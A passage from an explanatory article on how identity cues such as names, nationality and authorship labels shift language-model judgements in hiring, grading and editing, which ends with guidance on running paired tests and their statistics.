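# Identity bias in language models used for hiring, reviewing, grading, moderation and news editing

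## What an identity cue is and how it reaches the model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Organisations use these models to write, and increasingly to judge or edit what people have written. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a 2025 news release from the University of Zurich, mentions uses such as grading essays, moderating social media posts, summarising reports and screening job applications. In nearly all of these, the text is by or about somebody, and the model often receives some sign of who that is.

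Take an application for an entry-level job. The employer's software sends it to a model and asks whether the applicant, Greg Olson, should get a phone interview. Then the software sends the same application again, with the same school, the same earlier jobs and the same dates, but under the name Jamal Washington. If the answer goes from yes to no, the name made the difference. (This assumes that the model gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input, which is not always true.)

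An *identity cue* is any part of the input that signals who a person is, such as a name, pronoun, nationality, affiliation, dialect, membership or group label. *Identity-triggered bias* is a change in the model's output caused by an identity cue that should not matter to the task. Bias in either direction counts, whether the names lead a model to prefer Jamal Washington to Greg Olson or Greg Olson to Jamal Washington.

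### From application to answer

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran name swaps of this kind on fourteen models, using a set-up about as simple as a real use can get. The input first tells the model to act as a hiring manager and to answer with one word, "yes" or "no". It then gives the details of the job posting (firm, title, location, date), followed by the candidate's profile in JSON, a format that stores data in labelled fields. The name is in one field, and the education and employment history are in others.

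The model processes the name and the qualifications together. It splits the whole input into small pieces, called tokens, and uses all of them to compute a probability for every possible next token, with most of the probability here going to "yes" and "no". Suppose, with invented figures, that changing the name lowers the probability of "yes" by four percentage points, and that the model always outputs the likelier word. An application at 90 percent drops to 86 and still gets a yes, while one at 52 drops to 48 and gets a no. So a cue can shift the probability for every applicant but change the decision only for those near the borderline.

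Other uses have the same structure but a different output, which may be a score, a ranking or a piece of prose. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had models estimate a salary, rank ten suitable job titles and write a short recommendation for the same résumés. When a model works as an editor, the document is a draft article or a letter, and the output is a new version of it.

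### Kinds of cue

Some cues are explicit. In work announced by the University of Zurich, Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale told models that a statement came from "a person from China" without changing the statement. Pronouns and honorifics explicitly indicate gender, and "Mrs." also indicates marital status.

A name is weaker evidence. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), the economists Kline, Rose and Walters needed names that would indicate an applicant's race to employers. When they added first names to an existing list, they required at least 90 percent of people with each name to belong to the intended group. They had to accept a lower share for some surnames. In the 2010 US census, 87.5 percent of people called Washington were Black, but only 62.1 percent of people called Witherspoon were, while every white surname on their list was above 94 percent white.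 Names can also suggest education, income and citizenship, as Keita and colleagues point out, so an effect of the name "Jamal" could in principle be an effect of presumed class. Kline and colleagues tested for this among human employers by comparing individual first names within each race and sex. They could not detect any difference in how often employers contacted applicants, which suggests but doesn't prove that employers inferred little from the names besides race and sex.

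Other cues are proxies, which are facts about something else that correlate with group membership. A college, club, neighbourhood, dialect or habit of phrasing can be a proxy. Kline and colleagues used the year of high-school graduation to signal age, and used membership of a club such as the Gay-Straight Alliance to signal sexual orientation. They also listed a history club or the Young Republicans for some applicants, so that the effect of listing any club would not be mistaken for an effect of orientation.

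Proxies often carry real information as well as hinting at identity, which makes their effects hard to interpret. In the worked example from Keita and colleagues, two résumés have the same work history, word for word. One belongs to Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her), an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and the other to Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him), a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Combining cues this way is realistic, but "technical lead" and "people manager" also make different claims about what a person can do, and a model that assigns them different pay might be responding to those claims. The researchers therefore ran another experiment that kept the descriptors the same and changed only the name, honorific and pronouns.

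Finally, a text can mention a group without showing whether its author belongs to that group. A post that contains the word "gay" may come from a gay man, someone insulting him, or a reporter quoting the insult. A news story about a refugee may describe the refugee in detail without giving any information about the journalist. If the model treats such a text differently when the group label changes, it may harm the author, the people in the text, or both.

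### Where the cues get in

The hiring experiment by Kline and colleagues illustrates how many routes an identity cue can take. Each applicant's name went into a form on the employer's website. Where the site allowed it, the researchers also uploaded a PDF résumé, which they used to give the year of graduation because the form did not always ask for it. The résumé listed clubs under education and pronouns under the name. The researchers made each e-mail address from the applicant's first and last names and gave each applicant a home address within reach of the job. If an employer deleted the name field before passing such an application to a model, the model would still receive the name in the e-mail address and at the top of the PDF, along with every proxy in the file.

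Other inputs can leak identity in similar ways. A manuscript's title page lists the authors and their universities. An essay may carry the student's name in its file name or in a header that the school's software adds. An e-mail has a sender line and a signature. A news article has a byline and briefly describes each person it quotes. A moderation system can attach the account's display name, biography and location to a post that contains none of these. Often a template adds such details, and the person who wrote the model's instructions may never look at the finished input.

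### When a cue is relevant

The definition depends heavily on the words "should not matter to the task", because sometimes a cue should matter. The clearest case is in moderation, where some slurs are also words that members of the insulted group use for themselves, and a moderator who knows nothing about the speaker can't always tell which use they are seeing. In hiring, fluent Spanish is a qualification for a Spanish-language helpline, but for many other jobs it is mainly a hint at background. Keita and colleagues concede that a reader could consider some of the affiliations they added to the résumés professionally relevant.

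A statistical link is not enough to make a cue relevant. An employer might argue that it uses names only because they predict productivity on average. Economists call this statistical discrimination, as opposed to discrimination from dislike. US employment law forbids treating applicants differently by race for either reason, and Kline and colleagues expect courts to regard the productivity argument as a pretext. The same reasoning applies to a model that has picked up a correlation from its training text. Even if the correlation is accurate, each applicant still has a claim to be assessed on their own record.

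Some cases fall in between, and no definition will settle them. Whoever tests a system has to decide which cues the task permits, and should do so before seeing the results.

### Allocation and portrayal

Unfair allocation means a person loses something of value because of the cue, such as a job, a grade or a post that the platform takes down. Unfair portrayal means the model describes people differently because of the cue. In the work of Keita and colleagues, the salary estimates concern allocation and the written recommendations concern portrayal. The researchers counted adjectives of warmth ("empathetic") and agency ("decisive") in the recommendations for the female and male versions of each candidate.

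Allocation harm is easier to measure than portrayal harm, because acceptances can be counted and salaries added up. To measure portrayal harm, someone first has to decide which description is worse. Whether the word "empathetic" harms a candidate, for example, depends on the job and the reader. The two harms can also overlap, as when a recruiter decides whom to interview after reading only the model's summaries of their résumés. But a model can pass a test for one and fail a test for the other, so a good result on hiring decisions is weak evidence that the summaries are unbiased. In news editing, the harm is usually in the portrayal, because the person in the story hasn't applied for anything.

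### The paired test and the human baseline

The two applications from Greg Olson and Jamal Washington make up a *paired test*, in which a tester gives the model two inputs that are identical except for one identity cue and compares the outputs. A single pair shows little, because the application may be too strong or too weak for the cue to change the decision. Testers therefore repeat the swap over many texts and compare how often each group gets a favourable outcome. The difference between the two rates, in percentage points, is the *gap*.

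Long before language models existed, social scientists were running correspondence experiments, in which they send employers made-up applications that differ in a signal of identity. In the best-known one, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés and assigned the names at random. Résumés with white-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points over the rate of roughly 6.5 percent for Black-sounding names. According to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, better credentials raised callbacks by 30 percent for white-sounding names but brought no significant gain for Black-sounding ones.

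Kline and colleagues repeated the exercise on a far larger scale. They chose 108 very large US employers and applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each, every job in a different county. They normally sent eight applications for each job, in pairs a day or two apart, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair. In total, they sent 83,643 applications. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 percent of the white-named applicants and 23.0 percent of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2.1 points.

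This difference is 9 percent of the contact rate for Black names, compared with 50 percent in the earlier study. Discrimination may have been milder at these employers, but much of the contrast arises because their applicants heard back much more often, which makes a gap of any given size a smaller percentage. The gaps in percentage points are fairly close, at 3.2 in the earlier study and 2.1 in this one.

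Employers also differed considerably around the average. The fifth of employers with the largest racial gaps accounted for 46 percent of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was practically zero, but some employers clearly favoured men and others women. Real gaps can cancel out in the same way in a model's decisions, just as easily as in a labour market. A worker can in principle avoid a biased employer and apply elsewhere, though Kline and colleagues doubt that workers know which employers to avoid. If many employers screened with the same model, workers would have fewer alternatives.

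Gao and colleagues report a smaller gap for this experiment, 1.6 points, and describe it as the result "after conditioning on employer-by-occupation fixed effects", that is, after allowing for differences between employers and kinds of job. But in the original article, the estimate that allows for employer and job title has a mean gap of 1.96 points. Gao and colleagues probably took one of two other numbers in the article. The first, 1.60 points, is the constant term in a regression where the effect of a Black name can vary with the applicant's other traits. It is the gap for a man under 40 with no club, pronouns or associate degree on his résumé. For a woman who is otherwise the same, the regression implies a gap of about 3.0 points. The second number, 1.64, is the average of a modelled distribution of employers' gaps in the appendix.

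The gap for the average applicant is 2.1 points, which is the appropriate human baseline. The choice of baseline affects at least one comparison, because the oldest model that Gao and colleagues tested had a gap of 2.12 points, which is about equal to 2.1 but larger than 1.6.

The field experiments have limits as a yardstick for models. They cover entry-level jobs and stop at the first contact, before any interview. Their paired applications are also less closely matched than those in a model test. An employer would notice two copies of one résumé under different names, so Kline and colleagues randomly gave the two applicants in a pair different work histories and layouts, and often a different sex and age. The comparison between Black and white names is therefore fair only on average, over thousands of applications. A model that handles each request separately has no record of the first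 copy when the second arrives, so a tester can send it two copies that differ only in the name and examine the individual applications where the answer changed.

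## How naming the author changes the model's judgement of the same text

In *source attribution*, a tester gives a model an explicit identity cue by stating, truly or falsely, who wrote a text. In the *blind condition* of the same test, the model gets the text with no information about who wrote it or whom it concerns. Germani and Spitale (2025) compared the two conditions on a range of political and social topics in the preprint *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. *Science Advances* published the study in November 2025 as *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*. The figures below come from the preprint. The journal article's abstract has the same counts and main finding but no percentages.

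### The experiment

The researchers used four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner from the Chinese company Deepseek, xAI's Grok 2, and a large model from the French company Mistral. Each model first wrote 50 statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccination mandates, renewable energy and the war in Ukraine, for a total of 4,800 statements. The prompt asked for one paragraph on "the right position to hold".

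Each of the four models then rated all 4,800 statements, including its own, from 0 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, and added a very short explanation. It rated each statement ten times, once with no author named and nine times with a different author named in the prompt. The named author was "a person", a person from China, France or the US, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models, with its country. This produced 192,000 ratings. Every human author was fictitious, since models had written all the statements.

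When no author was named, the models nearly always agreed with the statements they rated. Average agreement on a scale of 0 to 100 was above 90 for every combination of writer and rater, and mostly around 95. Spitale concluded in the University of Zurich release that there is "no LLM war of ideologies". But the design made high ratings likely, because each statement was some model's idea of the correct position. The main exception to this agreement was Taiwan's sovereignty. Deepseek Reasoner rated its own statements on Taiwan 91.7 on average, and Grok 2's 56.3.

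When the prompt named "a person from China" as the author, average agreement fell in all four models. Across all topics, it fell most in the Chinese model, Deepseek Reasoner, by 6.18 points. On the three topics in international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), it fell by 24.43 points for Deepseek Reasoner, 14.22 for Grok 2 and 2.64 for o3-mini. Mistral's fall of 4.51 points was larger than o3-mini's but not statistically significant. The researchers used a rank-based test, which can give this result when a few ratings drop sharply and the rest hardly move, because the average then falls a lot but the ranking of the scores changes little.

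Deepseek Reasoner's agreement fell by an average of 6.18 points, but the change varied widely by topic. It fell by 23.19 points on Ukraine and rose by 1.17 on Gaza. Each topic had the same number of statements, so the average fall of 24.43 points across Ukraine, Gaza and Taiwan implies a fall of about 51 points on Taiwan. Taiwan and Ukraine together account for about half of the overall effect, and the other 22 topics average a fall of a little over 3 points.

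The university's release gives a larger figure, reporting that Deepseek reduced its agreement "by up to 75 percent" on geopolitical topics like Taiwan, but it doesn't explain the calculation. The preprint does not contain this figure. Deepseek Reasoner's blind average on Taiwan was about 79, so a fall of 51 points is a relative fall of about 65 percent. The 75 percent is probably also a relative fall, for a subset of the statements. That subset may be the statements from Grok 2, for which the preprint reports the strongest effects. Those statements started at 56, so for them the 75 percent could only be a relative fall.

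### Two ratings that fell to zero

One of the statements from Grok 2 called for recognizing Taiwan as a sovereign, independent state on the grounds of democracy and self-determination. Deepseek Reasoner rated its agreement at 85 when the author was given as "a person" and at 0 when the author was given as "a person from China". In the first case, it mainly discussed the coherence of the argument and objected only that the text overlooked complexities of the One-China policy, which treats Taiwan as part of China. In the second, it explained that a Chinese person would be expected to follow the One-China principle and so should not support Taiwanese independence.

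In the other example, Deepseek Reasoner wrote a statement in favour of universal, publicly funded healthcare with regulated private providers. Grok 2 rated it 95 when the author was described as "a person" and 0 when the author was described as "a person from the USA". Its explanation for the 0 was that the proposal did not match the American healthcare system.

Germani and Spitale chose these examples as illustrations, and each score is a single rating, so drops of this size are not typical. But the explanations resemble those in two further examples, which both refer to the Chinese state. Deepseek Reasoner's agreement with a defence of press freedom fell from 95 to 20 when the author was Chinese, and the explanation referred to China's state-controlled media. Agreement with a strongly pro-Ukrainian statement fell from 95 to 15, and the explanation referred to China's official neutrality.

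### Why the ratings fall

Germani and Spitale suggest that the models have learned to associate people from a country with its government's position. When the prompt names the author's country, the model rates the text from that position. A text defending Taiwanese independence gets a low rating when its author is described as Chinese because it conflicts with the Chinese government's position. Germani and Spitale do not think that hostility to Chinese people is the cause.

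If this is correct, the penalty should appear only where the statement conflicts with the expected view, and the pattern across topics mostly fits. Chinese authors received no visible penalty on environmental topics. Of the three information topics, Deepseek Reasoner showed a clear penalty on media freedom and government influence, but no significant one on health misinformation or social media regulation. On healthcare, the penalty fell on American authors, particularly in Grok 2's ratings. On Gaza, Deepseek Reasoner's agreement ratings were slightly higher for "Chinese" authors and 1.47 points lower for "American" ones, and Mistral's ratings moved in the same directions. The explanation would also fit Gaza if the models associate the Chinese government with a position closer to the statements than the American government's.

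A simpler explanation is that the training text contains many negative statements about China, so mentioning the country lowers the rating of any text that comes with it. This is at most a partial explanation. It could explain the smaller falls on public health and pandemic policy, where a Chinese author's expected view is less obvious, but it can't explain the American penalty on healthcare, and it fits poorly with the results on the environment and Gaza.

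Another possibility is post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust how a model responds. Germani and Spitale mention that a developer may train a model to follow an official line on sensitive topics. The best evidence comes from two very similar pro-independence statements by Grok 2. Deepseek Reasoner gave one a 50 when it was not told the author, and the other a 0 when the prompt named Deepseek Reasoner, "a LLM from China", as the author. The model's reasoning text before the answer showed a conflict between assessing the argument and keeping to the Chinese government's position. However, training by a Chinese company does not explain why Grok 2, an American model, had the second-largest fall on international politics. A rule about Taiwan alone would also not explain why the same kind of statement could get 50 or 85 without the word "China".

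Finally, the model may be rating something other than its agreement with the text. The prompt requests a rating of agreement but also mentions that the author is from China, and a model could treat that detail as something it is supposed to use. It might then rate how typical the text is of its author, or how believable the attribution is. A low believability rating would be reasonable, since the attribution was false. The journal abstract, which appears in the University of Zurich's *New Publication* notice, describes the ratings as the models' "own judgment of agreement". The prompt did request that, but the explanations about what a Chinese person should believe make it doubtful that the models always provided it.

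Some further tests could separate the four explanations, because each predicts a different set of results for Deepseek Reasoner:

| Test | Expected view | Negative associations | Training on sensitive topics | Different question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement supporting Beijing's position on Taiwan, by "a person from China" | No fall, perhaps a rise | Fall | No fall, perhaps a rise | No fall, perhaps a rise |
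| Pro-independence statement, by "a Chinese campaigner for Taiwan's independence" | Little or no fall | Fall | Fall | Little or no fall |
| Pro-independence statement, by "a person from China", with separate questions about agreement and typicality | Agreement falls | Agreement falls | Agreement falls | Agreement holds, typicality is low |

More than one mechanism may cause the change in judgement, and the mechanisms may differ between models. A model's explanations can't show which mechanisms caused a rating, because the model can give a reason that had no influence on it. Running the same prompts on an open model before and after post-training would be more informative.

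Who is harmed depends on why the models give lower ratings to text attributed to Chinese authors. If the cause is a general negative association with China, every Chinese author is at risk. If the models instead mark down text that departs from the view expected of its author, the penalty falls mainly on people who disagree with their own government, and a Chinese author who repeats the official position may not be penalised.

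### How far the result carries

Models generated the statements and already gave most of them high agreement ratings. A rating of 95 can fall by 95 points but rise by only 5, so the experiment could detect a label that lowers agreement much more easily than one that raises it. The experiment also covered few statements on the other side of each dispute, so the test in the first row of the table is still needed.

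Agreeing with a text is also different from rating its quality. A teacher can give a high mark to an essay whose conclusion they reject, and a model might do the same if asked to judge the writing or the evidence. So the experiment shows that the author's stated nationality can change how much a model says it agrees with a political opinion, but not that the same model would give a Chinese student a lower grade for an essay on photosynthesis.

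The four models are old, dating from November 2024 to January 2025. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) provides a partial check on much newer ones. Popov, an economist at Cardiff University, tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in late October 2026 on four of his own documents, including an overview of junior chess in Wales and an answer to an exam question. The models scored the quality of the writing from 0 to 10, and only the file name changed, for example from "Document_from_Chen" to "Document_from_Sergey". Each model scored each document 152 times under each name.

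On average, "Chen" scored 0.001 points lower than "Sergey" with GPT-6.1 Sol and about 0.05 lower with each of the other two models. These average differences are tiny, but the differences on individual documents were larger and went in both directions. Gemini 4 Argon gave "Chen" 0.24 points more than "Sergey" for the exam answer and 0.35 less for an extract from a popular book. All the documents scored between 2.5 and 6.8, so a third of a point is not negligible.

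This counts somewhat against the idea that any sign of a Chinese author lowers every rating, but it is not a replication. Popov used a surname instead of a nationality, asked about quality instead of agreement, and chose texts with no obvious connection to Chinese politics. The expected-view explanation predicts no consistent penalty for such texts, so the result fits it, and newer models might still mark down a defence of Taiwanese independence attributed to a Chinese author. The differences between documents are harder to interpret. They may have little to do with ethnicity, because almost any change in the input can shift a model's scores, and a test with one name per group can't separate the effect of the group from that of the particular name.

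### Text with an AI label

Germani and Spitale also found that attributing a text to a language model lowered agreement, but only very slightly. Compared with the blind condition, agreement fell by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for Deepseek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2. Agreement also fell for these models when the prompt gave the author as "a person", but by less. With o3-mini, both labels raised agreement, by 0.60 points for a language model and 0.67 for a person. Spitale took the overall pattern as a sign of "built-in distrust of machine-generated content", which is a strong interpretation of differences smaller than one point out of 100.

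Haverals and Martin (2025) found a much larger effect in *The human-authorship halo*. They took 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same 30 styles, then asked 13 models which passage in each pair matched the style better. The models chose GPT-4's version 49.4 percent of the time without authorship labels, 29.8 percent with correct labels, and 64.1 percent with the labels swapped. The difference between the two labelled conditions was 34.3 percentage points for the models and 13.7 for the 556 human participants who did the same task.

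The wording of the labels does not seem to cause the effect. The original labels named Queneau, a famous author, but the effect was about as large with plain "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" labels, and when the AI was called "award-winning". In a second experiment, 14 models judged texts from 14 models, and the difference was 25.8 points.

Much of the difference between the Queneau result and the tiny penalty in the agreement ratings probably comes from how the question was asked. In the Queneau experiment, the models had to choose between two passages that they picked about equally often when no author was named. A slight bias can reverse a choice that close, just as a name can reverse a borderline hiring decision, whereas a rating shifts only by the size of the bias. The same bias could therefore be hard to detect when a model scores texts one at a time, yet determine the result when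 it picks the better of two.

The models' reasons often changed along with their choices. For a version in Cockney, a London dialect, they chose GPT-4's text in 9 of 39 runs with correct labels and in 35 of 39 with swapped ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, given correct labels, praised the heavy phonetic spelling of the human version as a deep commitment to the accent, while Claude Sonnet 4, given swapped labels, called the same version "nearly incomprehensible". In the second experiment, the model switched to the other text in 32.5 percent of 5,846 pairs of explanations. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of these switches, but it can't explain the consistent shift towards the human label.

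The bias persists in newer models, at least in scores for writing. In a second study, Popov had three models write 90 texts and then had the texts scored under different file names. All three judges scored them 0.11 to 0.13 points lower on the ten-point scale under the names of AI models than under human names. Popov also reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored four documents he had written himself 0.12 points higher under AI labels, but the comparison group combined "Sergey" with a file that had no author's name, and Sonnet gave the unnamed file lower scores. His estimates imply that Sonnet scored these documents the same under AI labels as under "Sergey", while GPT-6.1 Sol scored them about 0.15 points lower under AI labels and Gemini 4 Argon about 0.25 points lower. Whether a model appears biased can therefore depend on whether AI labels are compared with a human label or with no label.

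Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, also found that both people and models gave higher trust ratings to text labelled as human. The clearest exception to this preference concerns logic. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed comments on news stories to 505 people and to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy. Labels attributed the comments to a human, an AI or both, or gave no source. People rated the logical accuracy of fallacious comments at about 3.4 out of 5 when they were labelled "human" and about 2.5 when they were labelled "AI". The models' ratings were largely stable, with no significant differences between labels after correction for multiple comparisons.

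One of the Queneau exercises suggests that labels may sway models even when there is a definite standard to apply. The exercise forbids the letter "e", and GPT-4's version contained nine of them. The models still chose that version in 23 of 36 runs when it had a human label, against 11 of 38 when it had an AI label. People chose it more often when it had the AI label. The number of runs is small, and models of that period were poor at counting letters, so they may not have noticed the violations. The models in the logic experiment were also mostly newer, and they rated one comment at a time. Any of these differences could explain why the label had so little effect there.

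A label can also present the work as the model's own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. To remove any trace of writing style, the researchers had each model select 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200, then had the models rate the selections on a seven-point scale. Selections labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9, and those labelled "another language model" about 4.5. All ten models gave higher ratings under the "own" label. The actual source of a selection made practically no difference to its rating.

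This seems to contradict the earlier results, but the wording of the prompts may explain the difference. In Germani and Spitale's experiment, every model except o3-mini agreed less with statements attributed to it than with unattributed ones, and Popov found that models did not consistently favour their own brand when judging human-written texts. Those prompts used names, such as "xAI Grok 2, a LLM from USA", which a model may not connect with itself, whereas "your own" is unambiguous.

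### Labels on retrieved documents

An author's name can also affect which sources a model cites. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for relevant documents, and the model uses them to write an answer with citations. The documents may come with their authors' names. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, added authorship information to the source documents for three models, and citation quality changed by 3 to 18 percent. The models could also be biased towards documents with an explicit human author. For news, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found that the outlet influences a model's citations more than the content does. Users of such systems see only the finished answer, so they have no score to compare with one given without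 the names.

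## How to run a paired test on a working system

The experiments described so far used prompts that researchers had written. An organisation that already uses a model needs to know how its system behaves with its own instructions, settings and incoming documents. An employer that screens applications with a model, for example, can change the names on real applications and rerun them through a copy of the system. The method is much the same for essays, manuscripts and posts.

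### Copying the system and sampling its inputs

The copy has to include everything that reaches the model in normal use: the instructions, the template that adds the applicant's details, the exact model version, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. The form of the answer can also change the result. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four models judge 210 résumés using several answer formats. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. When asked for a yes or no, however, the same model shortlisted the résumé every time, with or without the qualifications. An employer that uses yes-or-no answers should therefore test those, and can collect scores in a separate run to look for smaller effects.

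The applications should be a random sample of recent ones, including those from people who clearly don't qualify. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) developed a test at the staffing company ManpowerGroup for the software that employers use to collect and sort applications. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, they explain that a test with only qualified people can reveal that a cue makes the system reject good applicants, but not that it makes the system accept unsuitable ones.

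*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) contains 48 short profiles for decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. Borderline cases are the largest group because a cue changes those decisions most easily. Adding borderline cases makes a test more sensitive, but it also makes the gap larger than it would be in normal use. A tester who adds them should report results from the random sample separately.

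### Choosing the names

Names can suggest class as well as race. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this with data from five studies. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names in their own test. The volunteers always recognised the intended race, but they also took the Black names to be lower-class in 56 percent of ratings. They never did this with the white names. They took the Hispanic names to be foreign in 95 percent of ratings.

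Names also suggest age. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models choose between two first names to fill a blank in a sentence, and collected 300,000 answers. The models tended to choose older, more popular and white names, and age and popularity each had a larger effect than race. If the Black names on a list are newer or rarer than the white ones, testers could mistake an effect of age or popularity for an effect of race.

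To avoid this, the tester can match the name lists on traits other than race. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 American first names and of 26 other traits for 336 of them. An online tool, *Validated Names Selection*, has ratings of 600 names for race, income, education and citizenship. But the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis found that people are less likely to recognise a name as Black if highly educated Black parents tend to choose it, according to Contexts' *Black Names Aren't That Simple*. A class-matched list may therefore produce a smaller gap simply because it signals race more weakly. If the budget allows, it is worth running both a matched list and a list of highly distinctive names.

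Each group also needs many names, unlike the comparison of "Chen" with "Sergey", which used one for each. The lists from Kline and colleagues combine into about 500 full names per group, according to *Monocultural Biases* (2026), although the list for white men has only 19 first names. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 full names per group and put none of them on more than 12 résumés. A tester with a shorter list can leave out one name at a time and recalculate the gap to see whether it depends on a single name.

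The results of a test that varies names may not hold for other cues. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, signalled users' race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some of these cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others for white users. An employer should therefore test the cues that appear in the applications it receives.

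Tonneau and colleagues also compared three name lists and found that they changed the models' answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. This agreement doesn't show that the lists would produce the same gap, because the correlation between the effects of Black names and white names was also about 0.99. The models were probably reacting mostly to the presence of any name.

### Making and checking the versions

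The safest way to make the versions is to have ordinary software replace the name everywhere it occurs, including in the e-mail address and the file name. Keita and colleagues also ran an automatic check that rejected versions of a résumé if they differed in anything other than the intended cues.

Using a language model to write the versions is riskier, because it may change more than the cue. Yashwant and colleagues used one to add signals of gender, age, disability and other traits to neutral résumés, with instructions to preserve the skills. To check that the skills are unchanged, they propose comparing the system's score for the new version with its score for the original. But their test for bias uses the same difference, so a large difference could mean either that the rewriting damaged the résumé or that the system is biased. Comparing the two texts directly avoids this problem.

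The analysis software is also worth testing on cases with known answers. Morla and colleagues wrote a simulated model that took 25 points off the score of anyone with a Black woman's name, and confirmed that their software detected the penalty. The software also correctly measured a penalty of exactly zero for a simulated model that ignored names.

### Running each version more than once

The tester sends each version as a separate request and repeats at least some of them. Morla and colleagues found that Anthropic's Haiku gave the same score on only 35 percent of repeated requests, Sonnet on 45 percent and Fable on 56 percent. A small Llama model that they ran themselves at temperature zero gave the same score 97 percent of the time, so even that setting did not remove all variation.

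The repeats show how much of the difference within pairs would occur anyway. If 6 percent of pairs receive different decisions when the name changes, and 4 percent do when nothing changes, most of the changed decisions are probably ordinary variation. Two or three repeats are usually enough to estimate this, and the rest of the budget is better spent on more applications.

When a test compares more than two groups, ordinary variation can look like bias, because the gap between the highest and lowest of several random scores is larger on average than the gap between two. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues gave each profile six names, one per group, and found that the gap between the highest and lowest scores was about 2.4 times the gap between two identical requests. They took this for substantial bias, but normally distributed noise alone would give a ratio of about 2.25.

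To correct the mistake, they compared the spread across the six groups with the spread that noise alone would produce across six draws. They also used a randomisation test, which shuffles the group labels within each profile thousands of times. If the real differences between the groups' average scores are larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Counting the pairs that change

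When the system answers yes or no, the gap between the two groups' rates of "yes" depends only on the *discordant pairs*, in which the two versions receive different decisions. All other pairs add equally to both rates.

Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs through GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023. In 953 pairs, only the application with the white name got a yes, and in 443, only the one with the Black name did. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

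If the names made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The 1,396 discordant pairs would then split into about 698 and 698. *McNemar's test* measures how far the actual split is from an even one. If *b* and *c* are the two counts, the test statistic is

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

The 1 is a small correction for using whole numbers. The statistic is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level, so chance is not a credible explanation for this gap. With fewer than 25 discordant pairs, Yashwant and colleagues instead calculate the exact coin-toss probability.

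The gap can be small even when the decision often changes with the name. If the 1,396 pairs had split evenly between the two directions, the gap would have been zero, even though the decisions differed in 5.8 percent of all pairs. Some of these differences would be ordinary variation, which is another reason to repeat requests. A good report gives the count in each direction as well as the gap.

### Clusters and multiple comparisons

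McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. In the GPT-3.5-turbo test they were not fully independent, because each of the 6,006 job postings supplied four pairs. If something about a posting makes the model more biased, it can affect all four. In the extreme case where the four pairs always gave the same result, the test would effectively have 6,006 independent observations instead of 24,024, and the margin of error would be twice as large.

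To allow for this, Gao and colleagues used a clustered bootstrap. They drew 6,006 postings at random from their sample, with some repeated and others left out, and calculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. Treating every pair as independent gives the same interval to two decimals, so clustering hardly mattered here. It could matter much more if a tester made hundreds of pairs from a few dozen résumés. Pairs that share a name can also form clusters.

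Running many tests and reporting only the significant results is also misleading. If fourteen unbiased models are each tested once, independently, at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one appears biased is 51 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 14, or about 0.0036. Two of the fourteen models had racial gaps that were significant before this correction but not after it.

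Bonferroni is strict when there are dozens of tests. Yashwant and colleagues instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant. With either method, the tester should decide in advance which tests to count and how large a gap is acceptable. Morla and colleagues changed which tests they counted after seeing their data. They disclosed that four of their results were significant under the new rule, but six would have been under the original one.

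### How many pairs a test needs

The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap worth detecting and on the share of pairs that are discordant. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator*, an online tool, uses a formula published by R. J. Connor in 1987. If *g* is the gap and *d* the discordant share, both as fractions, the number of pairs is

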